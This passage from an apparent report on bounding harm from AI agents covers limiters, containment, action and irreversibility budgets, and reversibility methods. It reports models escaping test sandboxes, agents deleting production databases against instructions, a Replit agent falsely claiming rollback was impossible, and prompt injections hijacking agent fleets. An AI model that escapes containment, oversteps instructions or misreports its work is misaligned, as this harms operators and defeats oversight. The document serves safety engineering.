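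Li and Zhao go further and treat outside enforcement as a reason to remove defences from the model itself. That would be a mistake for any harm that the limiter can't cap. If a refund agent has customers' records and an email account, its own restraint may be those customers' main protection. Li and Zhao also concede that specifying *A* for open-ended tasks is still an open problem, as is working out how much authority an agent passes to other agents it starts.

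### Least privilege and nested containment

The principle of least privilege is to give each component only the permissions its task requires. This reduces the number of actions the limiter has to check. For example, if the refund agent cannot change a customer's bank details, the limiter needs no rule about when it may change them.

Results for the medical agent in the study by Hong and colleagues suggest that narrower tools can help. With two general-purpose tools for sending requests to the records system, the agent broke at least one enforceable requirement in 39% of tasks. With eight specific tools and still no rules in code, it did so in 23%, but it also completed slightly fewer tasks (59%, compared with 64%).

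Developers can also layer limits, so that an outer limit still holds when an inner one fails. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a sandbox, which is an isolated space for running a program, surrounded by restrictions on files and network connections, then by limits on the rate of requests, and finally by a cap on spending. The shop could add an outer layer by paying refunds from a bank account that never holds more than $20,000. The agent could then pay out no more than the balance, even if the payment service's cap failed.

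Layers add much less protection if they can all fail together. If the same administrator's password controls the sandbox, the payment service and the top-ups to the bank account, an agent that obtains the password gets past all three. Containment also reduces the work an agent can do, because the agent can reach fewer things. Huang and Zhou consider the main challenge to be finding the tightest containment that still lets the agent do its task.

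### A time limit that did nothing

Even developers who set out to prove that their limits hold can leave one unenforced. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) built a system in which an agent works on a task and a separate checker, which the agent can't edit, decides whether the work is finished. A manifest file limits the agent's attempts and time. They proved that every run must eventually stop, but then discovered that the time limit had no effect while the agent was working.

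All 69 of their manifests declared a time limit, but the software compared it with the clock only before each attempt. In one case the limit was 120 seconds, but a single attempt ran for over 300 before an unrelated default setting in another component stopped it. Anyone inspecting the system would have seen nothing wrong, because the software read the limit, validated it, displayed it before the run and recorded it afterwards.

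The missing enforcement had also hidden time limits that were too short. In 65 of the manifests, the limit was 60 seconds for up to ten attempts. The tests used a demonstration program that took about 0.4 seconds per attempt, so they never came close to the limit. Real agents took a median of 48 seconds per attempt, so ten attempts would have needed about eight minutes.

For every declared limit, Bhardwaj and colleagues now ask which test would fail if the code that enforces it were deleted. If no test would fail, the limit is only a label. When they removed their new enforcement as a check, a run with a two-second limit lasted 60.1 seconds. The shop could do the same by removing the refund cap from a copy of its payment service and running the tests. If they all still pass, none of them checks that the service refuses a refund over the limit.

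Proving theorems about the system didn't ensure that the software matched them. One theorem concerned a tamper-evident log, but the software didn't produce that log for four releases. Another result assumed that wind-down time was strictly less than half the total, but the code allowed exactly half. A test covered that case and passed because its author had copied the expected value from the code instead of working it out from the theorem.

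Bhardwaj and colleagues studied their own system, so their error rates don't show how common such flaws are elsewhere. They also cite a 2025 incident in another system, where nothing enforced an instruction to leave a production database alone, and the agent deleted the database after acknowledging the instruction.

### Test environments that were not isolated

The Anthropic incidents came from a similar gap between a stated limit and the real one. The people running the tests also thought the models were offline, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside company that built the test environments, knew the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

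The mistake went unnoticed for months. The earliest of the four incidents dates from January 2026, but Anthropic began its review only on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, but it missed some runs with internet access. It found the fourth incident in August, then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious.

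Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. By its account, the planned limit was therefore adequate, but nobody had confirmed that it was in place.

Telling the models that they were offline did not block their network access, and probably made matters worse by encouraging them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase such boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. It also asks them to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision before the real test begins. When Anthropic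 reviewed its own internal tests, it found several more sandboxes with misconfigurations that models had used, though none of these cases compromised outside systems.

These models were running without their usual safeguards, in exercises where they were told to attack something, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would misuse an open connection. They are much better evidence of how the people who set up the environments can make mistakes. Two specialist organisations were wrong about a basic premise, and an ordinary company could easily be wrong about it too.

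In the OpenAI case, the environment really was sealed, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw. Checking the configuration would have caught the open connection in Anthropic's tests but probably not the flaw in OpenAI's sandbox. A safety case that relies on isolation needs evidence that the barrier is in place and that it can withstand the agent.

### Whether this only moves the burden of proof

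A critic could object that the developer has only replaced a proof that the agent behaves well with a proof that the limiter works, that the agent can't get around it and that nobody has misconfigured it. Hatfield-Dodds raised much the same objection to proofs that depend on a model of the world.

The objection is right that a burden remains. Wu and colleagues state explicitly that a system can meet their standard and still have routes that bypass the checker. The standard also can't ensure that the evidence is true, or that the system carrying out an approved action does exactly what the permit allows. The company that deploys the agent has to rule out these failures itself.

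But the remaining burden of proof is much lighter. The code that enforces a refund cap may be a few dozen lines long, and an engineer can state exactly what it should do, which nobody can do for a large language model. The shop can also test the cap directly by requesting a refund of $251, or a 41st refund in one day, from the agent's own account.

The limiter's surroundings are harder to verify, and they change more often. An engineer might give the agent a new tool, connect another account or loosen a network setting to fix an unrelated problem, and any of these could open a route around the cap without changing the limiter's code. So the shop would have to repeat its tests and review the agent's permissions after every such change. Safety engineers have a system of grades for the separate question of how dependable the limiter must be.

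## Action budgets that limit how much an agent can do

A limiter can enforce an action budget, which caps the number, cost or possible loss of the actions an agent may take in a given period. Developers already use such budgets, mostly to control their own spending, but a budget that controls spending well may not limit other harm at all.

### Four kinds of budget

Suppose a company lets an agent maintain its customer database. The company could set any of these budgets:

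| Budget | Example | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 40 commands a day | Delete the whole database with one command |
| Rate | 10 commands a minute | Run 14,400 commands in a day |
| Money spent | $50 a day in model and tool fees | Delete the database for a few cents |
| Possible loss | $10,000 a day in losses the company can't recover | Cause larger losses if the company underestimates what an action can cost |

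A rate limit mainly gives people time to react. If staff need half an hour to notice a problem and stop the agent, a limit of ten commands a minute allows at most 300 bad commands. If nobody is watching, the limit only slows the damage.

A budget can cap the money an agent spends. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, until the team running them received a $47,000 bill. Ye and Tan compared eight frameworks for building agents and found that all of them could limit iterations and running time, but none had a built-in cost budget. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending between 2023 and 2026. Khan found them by searching public bug reports for such failures, so the collection doesn't show how common they are.

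When the harm is the money agents spend, a spending cap bounds it, as long as the software counts correctly. Counting correctly is harder when several agents share a budget. In Khan's tests, agents overspent in all 30 trials when they could all check the balance before any of them had recorded a payment. They never overspent when a lock made them take turns.

Budgets are also harder to enforce when an agent hands work to other agents. Ye and Tan require that the budgets an agent gives its helpers never add up to more than its own. *Concordat* (2026) describes a software library for agents that enforces a similar rule by subtracting each helper's budget from the parent agent's. But an early version of the library accepted negative amounts, so an agent that gave its helper a budget of minus $100 would have raised its own by $100.

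### Why one action can't always count as one

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, whose ledger for agents was described earlier, compare a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract. If each counts as one action, no single limit works well. If a company allowed two actions a day because it was worried about contracts, its agent could hardly draft anything, but if it allowed 100 to leave room for drafts, the agent could sign 100 contracts.

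Counting dollars instead of actions helps, but it treats a cancelled $50,000 draft the same as a signed $50,000 contract, though the draft costs the company nothing and the contract might cost it the full amount. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore count each action's residual loss against the agent's limit. Residual loss is what remains after any possible reversal, refund or repair. They call this limit an "irreversibility budget".

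### How the irreversibility budget works

The action budget is enforced by software that runs beneath the agents. Every action has to pass through this software, including, for example, an agent's attempt to place a $40,000 order with a supplier.

1. The software works out what kind of action this is from the tool and the details of the request. It doesn't accept the agent's own description. If it can't identify the action, it charges for the most expensive kind that fits.
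2. A pricing service estimates the residual loss. Nobody knows in advance how much of the money the company could get back, so the service charges an amount that the loss should exceed only 5% of the time. In the authors' example this is 52% of the order's value, or $20,800.
3. The software checks three ledgers, which belong to the agent, the workflow it is part of, and the "tenant", meaning the company that owns the agents. If the charge would take any of the three over its budget, the software refuses the order.
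4. If the charge fits, the software reserves it in all three ledgers at once, so that no other agent can claim the same room.
5. If the order goes through, the software confirms the charge. If the agent cancels the order or successfully undoes it, the software gives the charge back.

In symbols, a ledger with budget B accepts a charge c only if

reserved + committed + c ≤ B

where "committed" is the total for actions that have already happened and "reserved" is the total for actions that the software has approved but not yet confirmed.

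*Agent libOS* (2026) describes another system for running agents. Before an action starts, the system reserves the most of the budget that the action could use. If it can't determine afterwards how much the action used, it counts the full reserved amount as used. The reservation has to come first because discovering an accounting error afterwards doesn't undo the action.

### Fifty purchasing agents

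Mohammadi and Bindschaedler imagine a company with fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The company will tolerate $250,000 of residual loss in a trading day. When a supplier's prices jump, all fifty agents decide to buy immediately.

If 50 agents each place one order for $50,000, they commit the company to $2.5 million without breaking any limit. If the company recovers 75% of this, the average in the example, it loses $625,000.

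Each order uses $26,000 of the shared budget. Nine orders use $234,000, and a tenth would bring the total to $260,000, so the software refuses it. At the average recovery rate, the company loses $112,500 on the nine orders.

This is still not a worst-case bound, because the company would lose $450,000 on those nine orders if it recovered nothing. To guarantee a loss of at most $250,000, it would have to charge each order its full $50,000 and stop after five. The lower charge lets the agents place four more orders but gives up that guarantee.

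Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the idea in 300 simulated runs of 1,000 time steps each. They set the typical order at about $15,000. Each agent had a 0.05% chance of proposing an order at each step in calm periods, but the price jump raised this to 5% for 50 steps. On average, the agents together would propose about 125 orders during those 50 steps and about 24 in the other 950.

With only individual caps and rate limits, the fleet exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, with an average loss of 2.4 times the tolerance. With the shared budget, the fleet never exceeded the tolerance. Further runs varied the number of agents but kept the tolerance at $250,000.

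| Agents | Average loss with individual caps | Average loss with the shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance | About 0.48 × tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 × tolerance | About 0.48 × tolerance |
| 200 | 9.7 × tolerance | About 0.48 × tolerance |
| 1,000 | 48 × tolerance | About 0.48 × tolerance |

The figure of 48 mostly follows from the set-up. Twenty times as many agents lost twenty times as much, and a company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably tolerate a larger loss than one with fifty. The result still shows that caps on individual agents don't bound the total loss if somebody can start more agents.

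Dividing the $250,000 equally among the fifty agents would bound the total, but each agent would get only $5,000. The charge on a typical $15,000 order is $7,800, so most agents couldn't place even one.

The simulation also included an attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces small enough to pass the individual caps, which let all of it through. The shared budget let through $459,000, however small the pieces were, because it counted the money at risk rather than the number of transfers.

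A circuit breaker, which stops every agent once losses reach the tolerance, did worse than the budget. Losses ended slightly above the tolerance when the breaker detected them instantly, and at 2.2 times the tolerance when it detected them 50 steps late.

### What happens when the prices are wrong

The shared budget kept the fleet within its tolerance partly because Mohammadi and Bindschaedler had set the charges correctly. When they halved the charges, the fleet exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs. When they quadrupled them, the agents could complete only 5% of the business they proposed. Charging too much is the safer mistake, because a company soon notices that its agents can buy very little but may not notice that charges are too low until it has lost money.

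Wrong labels did more damage. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, they moved $1.0 million and the fleet exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs. The design tries to prevent this by not letting agents label their own actions, but it then relies entirely on the people who maintain the list of action types.

The budget can also fail when every label is right and nobody is attacking. The event that makes all the agents buy may also make the orders harder to cancel. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated this by cutting average recovery from 75% to 25% during the burst. The fleet then exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs, while the ledger showed no problem. At 25% recovery, the company in the nine-order example would lose $337,500.

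Raising the charges during the burst helped only if it happened almost immediately. With a delay of five steps in a 50-step burst, the fleet still exceeded its tolerance in 39% of runs, and after a delay of ten steps, raising the charges did not help.

Charging the full price of every order would avoid all of these failures, at least where the company can't lose more than it pays, but agents would complete less business. On a mix of refundable and final purchases, they completed 1.8 times as much business when the budget charged for residual loss as when it charged the full price. That ratio fell to 1.2 as the types of purchase became more alike.

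I think a developer who wants to make a bounded-harm claim should usually accept this drawback. A budget based on estimated recovery can still be useful, but the developer should say that it makes large losses unlikely, and must justify the estimates.

### Work that the budget blocks

A shared budget also stops legitimate work. In the main simulation, all routine orders before the price jump went through, but only 14% of orders during the jump did. Some of the refused orders were presumably good, since buying quickly may be sensible when prices are rising. Once the agents had used up the budget, later orders had to wait until the next period.

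Doubling the budget let more of the burst through, but the fleet then exceeded its tolerance in 33% of runs.

An attacker can exploit a shared action budget by using it up on purpose. When a hijacked workflow competed with an innocent one for the same budget, the innocent workflow completed only 48% of its work. Giving each workflow its own smaller budget within the company's total raised this to 89%. An attacker could also get 72% of a campaign through by spreading it over three budget periods, because the budget reset each period.

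The company can let people approve orders that exceed the budget. Allowing up to 50 such approvals per period brought completed work after the burst back to 93% and added $75,000 to the amount at risk. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler record these approvals separately and don't count them as failures of the budget. This is reasonable for tracking who made a decision, but the company can lose the money either way. A harm bound for this fleet would have to include the most that people could approve, which might be fifty orders of $50,000. An agent that can persuade people might well get those approvals.

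### Whether agents really act together

The case for a shared budget is much stronger if agents tend to do the same thing at the same time. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for evidence of this in 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public sets of test tasks, AgentDojo (the simulated attacks mentioned earlier) and τ-bench (which mainly simulates customer service).

About 22% of the agents' tool calls changed something outside the agent, for example by sending a payment or deleting a record. In τ-bench, the task largely determined which of these actions an agent took. In AgentDojo, 35 planted instructions each appeared in at least 20 runs, with agents working on different tasks. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered the same instruction took the same outside action, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48%.

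The τ-bench result isn't very surprising, because agents given the same refund request should often do the same thing. The AgentDojo result is more worrying because it suggests that one malicious document in a shared folder could hijack much of a fleet of agents at once.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler conclude that correlated actions are "the common case". That seems too strong, because the evidence comes from separate test runs, not a fleet of agents working for one company. The records also show only that agents take similar actions, not whether the resulting losses become harder to recover at the same time. That is what made the budget fail in the simulation, and there is still no real evidence on how often it happens.

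### Pricing each action against reserve capital

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) borrows a similar idea from insurance, where insurers hold reserves to cover claims they may have to pay. Its Actuarial Action Interface gives an agent a fixed amount of reserve capital, and each risky action must use some of it.

The interface sorts actions into seven classes: reading data, adding data, changing data, destroying data, small payments, large payments and commitments to outsiders. It handles each action in three stages. At the quote stage, it calculates how much reserve the action needs. At the bind stage, it sets that reserve aside and issues a permit for the action. At the commit stage, it lets the action proceed only if neither the action nor the relevant data has changed since the quote.

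If there isn't enough reserve, the interface substitutes a safer action. For example, it might preview a database change instead of making it, or turn a large refund into a draft for a person to approve. This is more useful than a refusal because it keeps some of the agent's work.

Chen tested the interface on a live database with three AI models. In one task, the agent had to clean up a table that looked unused but that other systems needed. Deleting the table required a reserve of about 6,359 units. With a budget of 500, the interface prevented every loss that the unrestricted agents had caused, in all 30 runs across two tasks. This is encouraging, but it mainly shows that the software worked as designed, since the budget was too small to allow the harmful actions.

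With a budget of 6,500, two of the models deleted the table in all five of their runs, and the third did so in two of five. The budget was now large enough to allow this mistake. A company that never wants an agent to delete a table should forbid the action outright, because a budget permits any action that fits within it.

Chen also found a serious gap in an early version. A $500 refund needed a reserve of 675 units, so a budget of 500 blocked it. But small payments needed no reserve at all, so an agent could give away the same $500 as ten $50 coupons. Chen closed this gap by adding up each customer's payments. If E is the total in dollars, the required reserve is now

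1.5 × (E − 50)

or zero if E is $50 or less. Ten coupons therefore need 675 units, like the single refund. The interface also has to price all ten together before it issues any of them. Otherwise a budget of 500 would still let out the first seven.

The new rule adds up payments for each customer of each merchant over a certain period, and the first $50 still doesn't draw on the reserve. The shop in the earlier examples has 100,000 customers, so a misbehaving agent could give away $5 million in coupons without using any reserve. The shop would need a further limit on the total across all customers. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's ledgers are better suited to limiting that total because they add up losses for the whole company.

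Chen proves that total losses stay within the total reserve with a stated probability, as long as each reserve is large enough with its own stated probability. This guarantee is weaker than a worst-case bound, and it again depends on the prices. Chen leaves a direct test of the condition on reserves to later work. The interface also doesn't count reading data against the budget, and Chen says it doesn't protect against stolen passwords or data theft.

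### A simpler budget for military agents

In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a simpler budget for military agents. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 for how hard it is to undo. A database lookup scores 0, and transmitting an authorisation to release a weapon scores 1. The system adds up the scores, and when the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must stop and ask permission to continue.

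Groups of agents also share a budget. In Sahoo's invented scenario, eight surveillance drones can each use up to 5 points, but the group can use only 25 in total, so they can't all use their full allowance. Sahoo reports no experiments and concedes that the measures still need calibrating.

A commander could understand this scheme quickly, which is an advantage in a military operation. But it has several weaknesses as a harm bound. The agent stops only after its total has reached the limit, so a drone that has used 4.9 points could still take an action worth a full point. No action can score more than 1, even if it is far worse than another action that scores 1. Twenty actions at 0.05 points each also use as much of the budget as one weapon release, and it is hard to see why those should be equivalent.

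Mohammadi and Bindschaedler object that simple addition works better for a few closely supervised agents than for a large fleet whose members may all react to the same event. They are right, but their own ledger also adds up charges. It failed for a similar reason when recovery fell for every order at once.

The commander can also keep renewing the budget, so the scheme limits what agents do between approvals but not the total harm over a mission, unless someone also limits the renewals.

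### Knight Capital and limits on automated trading

Stock markets have dealt with fast automated systems for much longer. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million because of a software error that lasted about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, investigated and published a detailed account in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

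Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. A technician updated the program on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. That server's old code no longer kept track of how much of an order it had filled, so it kept sending new orders for shares that customers had already received. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades.

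Many of Knight's unwanted shares went into an account with a limit of $2 million, but nothing connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. They grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit of $2 million might have stopped the trading almost at once.

Knight had a tool for monitoring its positions, and senior staff saw positions building up in the account. But the tool showed trades only after they had happened, didn't display the limits and couldn't block anything. When staff tried to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Some of Knight's trading groups also had position limits that didn't count pending orders. A budget that reserves room for each action before it happens avoids this mistake.

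American brokers were already supposed to prevent this kind of accident. Under Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", a broker must have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed a preset limit on its total credit or capital. The controls must also check for orders with an unreasonable price or size and for apparent duplicates (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The broker must have direct and exclusive control of the limits and review them at least once a year. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

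The rule is much like a shared action budget because it covers the broker's total as well as individual orders, and it applies before an order reaches the market. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) adds that a broker with separate controls for different exchanges has to coordinate them. The staff leave the size of the limit to the broker's "reasonable business judgment", but expect the broker to be able to justify it.

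These limits can't stop every bad trade, because a mistaken order that is small enough and looks normal will pass. Limiting the size of a position also doesn't limit the loss from it. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, but it could have lost more if prices had moved further. Some of those positions were bets that prices would fall, which have no maximum loss because a share price can keep rising.

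A broker's own limit also doesn't bound the harm to everyone else. Knight's trades helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices. If many brokers' systems react to the same event, each can stay within its limit while together they disrupt the market. The same would be true of purchasing agents at many companies.

Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It didn't consider what would happen if the program that sent the orders malfunctioned.

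## Reversibility and which harms can be undone

A company can let its agents do more if it can undo their mistakes. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler rely on this when, for each action, they count only the loss they expect to remain after recovery. But "undo" can mean several things, and a developer who confuses them will probably understate the harm.

### Three meanings of "undo"

Sometimes "reversible" means that the earlier state can be restored exactly, as when an engineer recovers a deleted file from a backup. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a proposal for the software that runs agents, uses a strict definition, under which an action is reversible only if that software can restore the earlier state on its own from a recent snapshot. Deleting a file from somebody else's server doesn't qualify, even if the server's owner would probably help restore it.

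Compensation makes up for an effect without removing it. If an agent charges a customer twice, the shop can refund one charge, but the customer was short of money in the meantime and may have missed a rent payment. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes between actions with an exact inverse, actions that can only be compensated for at a cost, and actions that can't be compensated for at all. Once the agent has acted, a better model or prompt can't reduce the cost of compensation.

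A safety case needs to show that recovery is possible within a stated time and at a stated cost. A shop might manage for four hours without its order records, but a hospital that loses its medication records for that long may give patients the wrong drugs. Restoring every record afterwards doesn't help those patients.

### Reversibility depends on the circumstances

Whether an action is reversible depends on the states in which it might be taken. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021), a paper on automated planning, defines reversibility relative to a set of possible states, S. An action is "uniformly S-reversible" if one fixed sequence of further actions undoes it from every state in S where the action is possible. For example, deleting a file is uniformly S-reversible if a backup exists in every state in S, because restoring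 the backup always works. If S also includes a state where the file can be deleted but has no backup, the deletion is not uniformly S-reversible.

A small difference in how data is deleted can determine whether it can be recovered. In spring 2026, customers of Railway, a cloud hosting company, had 48 hours to restore a volume (a virtual disk) that they had deleted through its website. The same deletion through the company's API, the interface that programs use, was immediate and permanent, as a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*. Another customer, posting as muckenhammer-create in *Production Data Loss*, learned that the 48 hours didn't cover a volume that somebody had wiped instead of deleting. Agents mostly work through APIs, so they may well use the route with less protection.

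An agent can also make its own actions irreversible. Deleting either a file or its backup does little or no harm while the other survives, but deleting both destroys the data. The developer therefore has to estimate the harm from the two deletions together, as with reading confidential documents and sending email.

### Five harms put to the test

| Harm | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | Possible compensation |
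|---|---|---|
| Deleted file | Yes, while a separate copy survives | Recreating the file |
| Sent email | No, once someone has read it | A correction or apology |
| Leaked password | No | A new password |
| Payment | Only if the money comes back | A refund, perhaps minus a fee |
| Injury | Sometimes, by healing | Damages |

Of a deleted file, leaked data and a payment, only the file is easy to recover within a stated time and cost. A new password prevents further break-ins but doesn't retrieve what a thief has already copied, and a customer can't change a leaked date of birth. Recovering a payment depends on who received it, because a supplier may be contractually required to refund a cancelled order, but a fraudster will keep the money.

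An injury may heal, but the pain and lost time can't be undone, and later good conduct doesn't make up for them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which can't compensate for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

### Measuring irreversible damage

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program (also called an agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, have tried to measure reversibility exactly. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted an agent to avoid needless damage without a list of everything it mustn't break. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs, so banning all irreversible actions would be too strict. They subtract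 a penalty from the reward instead:

r − β × d

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, and β sets how much weight d gets.

Using the starting state of the world as the baseline can make the agent interfere with events it didn't cause. In one simulated room, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry diner. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes it off the belt to preserve the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its latest step.

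The penalty should also grow with the damage. If d depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability averages the loss of access over all possible states:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

R(x; s) is how easily the agent can reach state s from the current state x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and b is the baseline. Suppose a room has two vases, both intact in the baseline, which the agent can break but not mend. All four combinations of intact and broken vases are reachable from the baseline. If R counts only whether a state is reachable, d is the fraction of these combinations that the agent can no longer reach. Breaking one vase leaves two combinations reachable, so d is 0.5. Breaking both leaves one, so d is 0.75.

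With this measure and the latest-step baseline, the agents in small grid worlds avoided every bad incentive that Krakovna and colleagues tested for. But d wouldn't work as a harm bound, because it counts lost possibilities rather than value. In a room with a hundred vases, the first broken vase would score 0.5, and the other 99 together would add less than 0.5.

### Learning which actions are irreversible

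Nobody could list every reachable state of a real company's systems, so *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret et al., 2021) estimates reversibility from experience. It defines an action's degree of reversibility in a given state as the highest probability of returning to that state that the agent could achieve through its later actions. A second version counts only returns within K steps.

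To estimate whether an action can be reversed, the researchers train a neural network to predict which of two observations came first. If broken vases always appear after intact ones, breaking a vase is probably irreversible. One of their methods penalises the agent for changes that look hard to reverse, and another blocks actions that would cause them. In simple simulated tasks, they trained agents that never failed and caused no side effects.

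Grinsztajn and colleagues also prove that the score they estimate is at least half the true degree of reversibility, given how the agent currently behaves. If the score is 0.01, the agent has at most a 2% chance of returning to its earlier state. But the true figure could still be low when the score is high, so the method can flag an action as irreversible but can't certify that one is reversible. A developer would need that certification to subtract recoverable harm from a harm bound.

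*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method because it judges reversibility over a short, fixed time window and applies one threshold to every situation. It uses a running estimate instead and adds an explicit rollback step. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a reversibility classifier to decide when an agent should ask a person for help.

### What asking for help can guarantee

Asking for help has a stronger theoretical basis. Plaut and colleagues imagine an agent choosing between two unfamiliar actions, one of which leads permanently to high rewards and the other to low rewards. The agent can't find out which is which without trying one. Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming agents can recover from any error.

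Access to a mentor does not always let an agent avoid catastrophe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) showed that, in general, any learning method either keeps asking for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. However, if the mentor's behavior belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, the agent can learn it safely by asking, and needs to ask less and less often.

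The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. Over time, the average amount by which the agent falls short of the mentor's performance approaches zero, and so does the rate at which it asks the mentor for help. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one situation applies to similar ones.

Progress may be very slow, though. The proved limit on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps reduce the guaranteed average shortfall by a factor of about 32 when n is 1, but by less than 2 when n is 10, and real situations have far more than ten dimensions.

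These results are also averages, and they apply to an agent that follows the prescribed method. A bounded-harm claim would need a limiter to determine which actions wait for a person.

### Delaying the actions that nobody can undo

The saga, which dates from 1987, is one of the methods database engineers use to handle jobs that fail halfway. It pairs each step with a compensating step, and if something fails, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. Suppose an agent books a hotel, a car and a flight and emails the traveller a confirmation. If the flight booking then fails, a saga can cancel the car and the hotel, perhaps for a fee, but it can't take back the email.

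Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, handle this by treating the steps differently:

1. Atomix makes the bookings immediately, because it can cancel them.
2. It holds the email and tells the agent that the message is in a queue.
3. When the agent has finished, Atomix closes the list of actions and waits until no earlier, conflicting work on the same bookings can still arrive.
4. It then sends the email, or discards it and cancels the bookings.

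The test used 500 emails that should not have been sent, for reasons such as a failed tool or a change of plan.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restarting from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the email mislabelled | 300 |

Every method in the comparison delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two methods besides Atomix also sent no wrong emails, but they needed more code for each tool. The result with incorrect labels matters most for a safety case, because it shows that Atomix, like the irreversibility budget, depends on correct labels.

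Atomix stood out less at recovering from faults, where it did about as well as restarting from a checkpoint. In customer-service tasks with a 30% chance of a fault at each tool call, Atomix finished 17 of 30 cleanly, compared with 16 for checkpoint restarts and at most two for the other methods. If a job ends with two irreversible actions, Atomix may complete one and then fail at the other. Software on the company's side can't prevent this unless the outside services cooperate.

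Atomix leaves developers to add a check on whether an action is harmful. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) includes one. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step looks normal, but the message could give away the key. Cordon makes file changes in a temporary copy, holds messages in an outbox and records which results came from which sources. It checks the whole task against a policy before it applies the changes and releases the messages.

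Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks in the main test. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only after the damage was done. Chen and colleagues built the tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds.

The rollback results are more useful for a safety case. Cordon undid failed file changes in about four milliseconds, and work could resume in all 15 trials. Resetting the files with Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, left a median of 73 differences, and work could not resume in any trial. With an extra cleanup command, work could resume in 12 of 15. The other three failed because Git hadn't fully restored file permissions.

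Discarding a temporary copy undoes any changes the agent made to it, but the policy check depends on detecting harm and may miss some. Once a message has left the outbox, Cordon can only record what happened and help with repairs.

### Databases that agents deleted

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was meant to prevent any changes. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one and got the data back, as Vanlightly recounts in a blog post. The news site The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. An agent's claims about what it can undo are poor evidence of whether a harm is reversible.

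On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code wiped the database and automatic snapshots of DataTalks.Club, a course platform. Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the software to misidentify what was safe to delete. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer responsible, wrote in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that Amazon's support staff restored two and a half years of coursework in about 24 hours. He had to upgrade to a more expensive support plan to get their help quickly.

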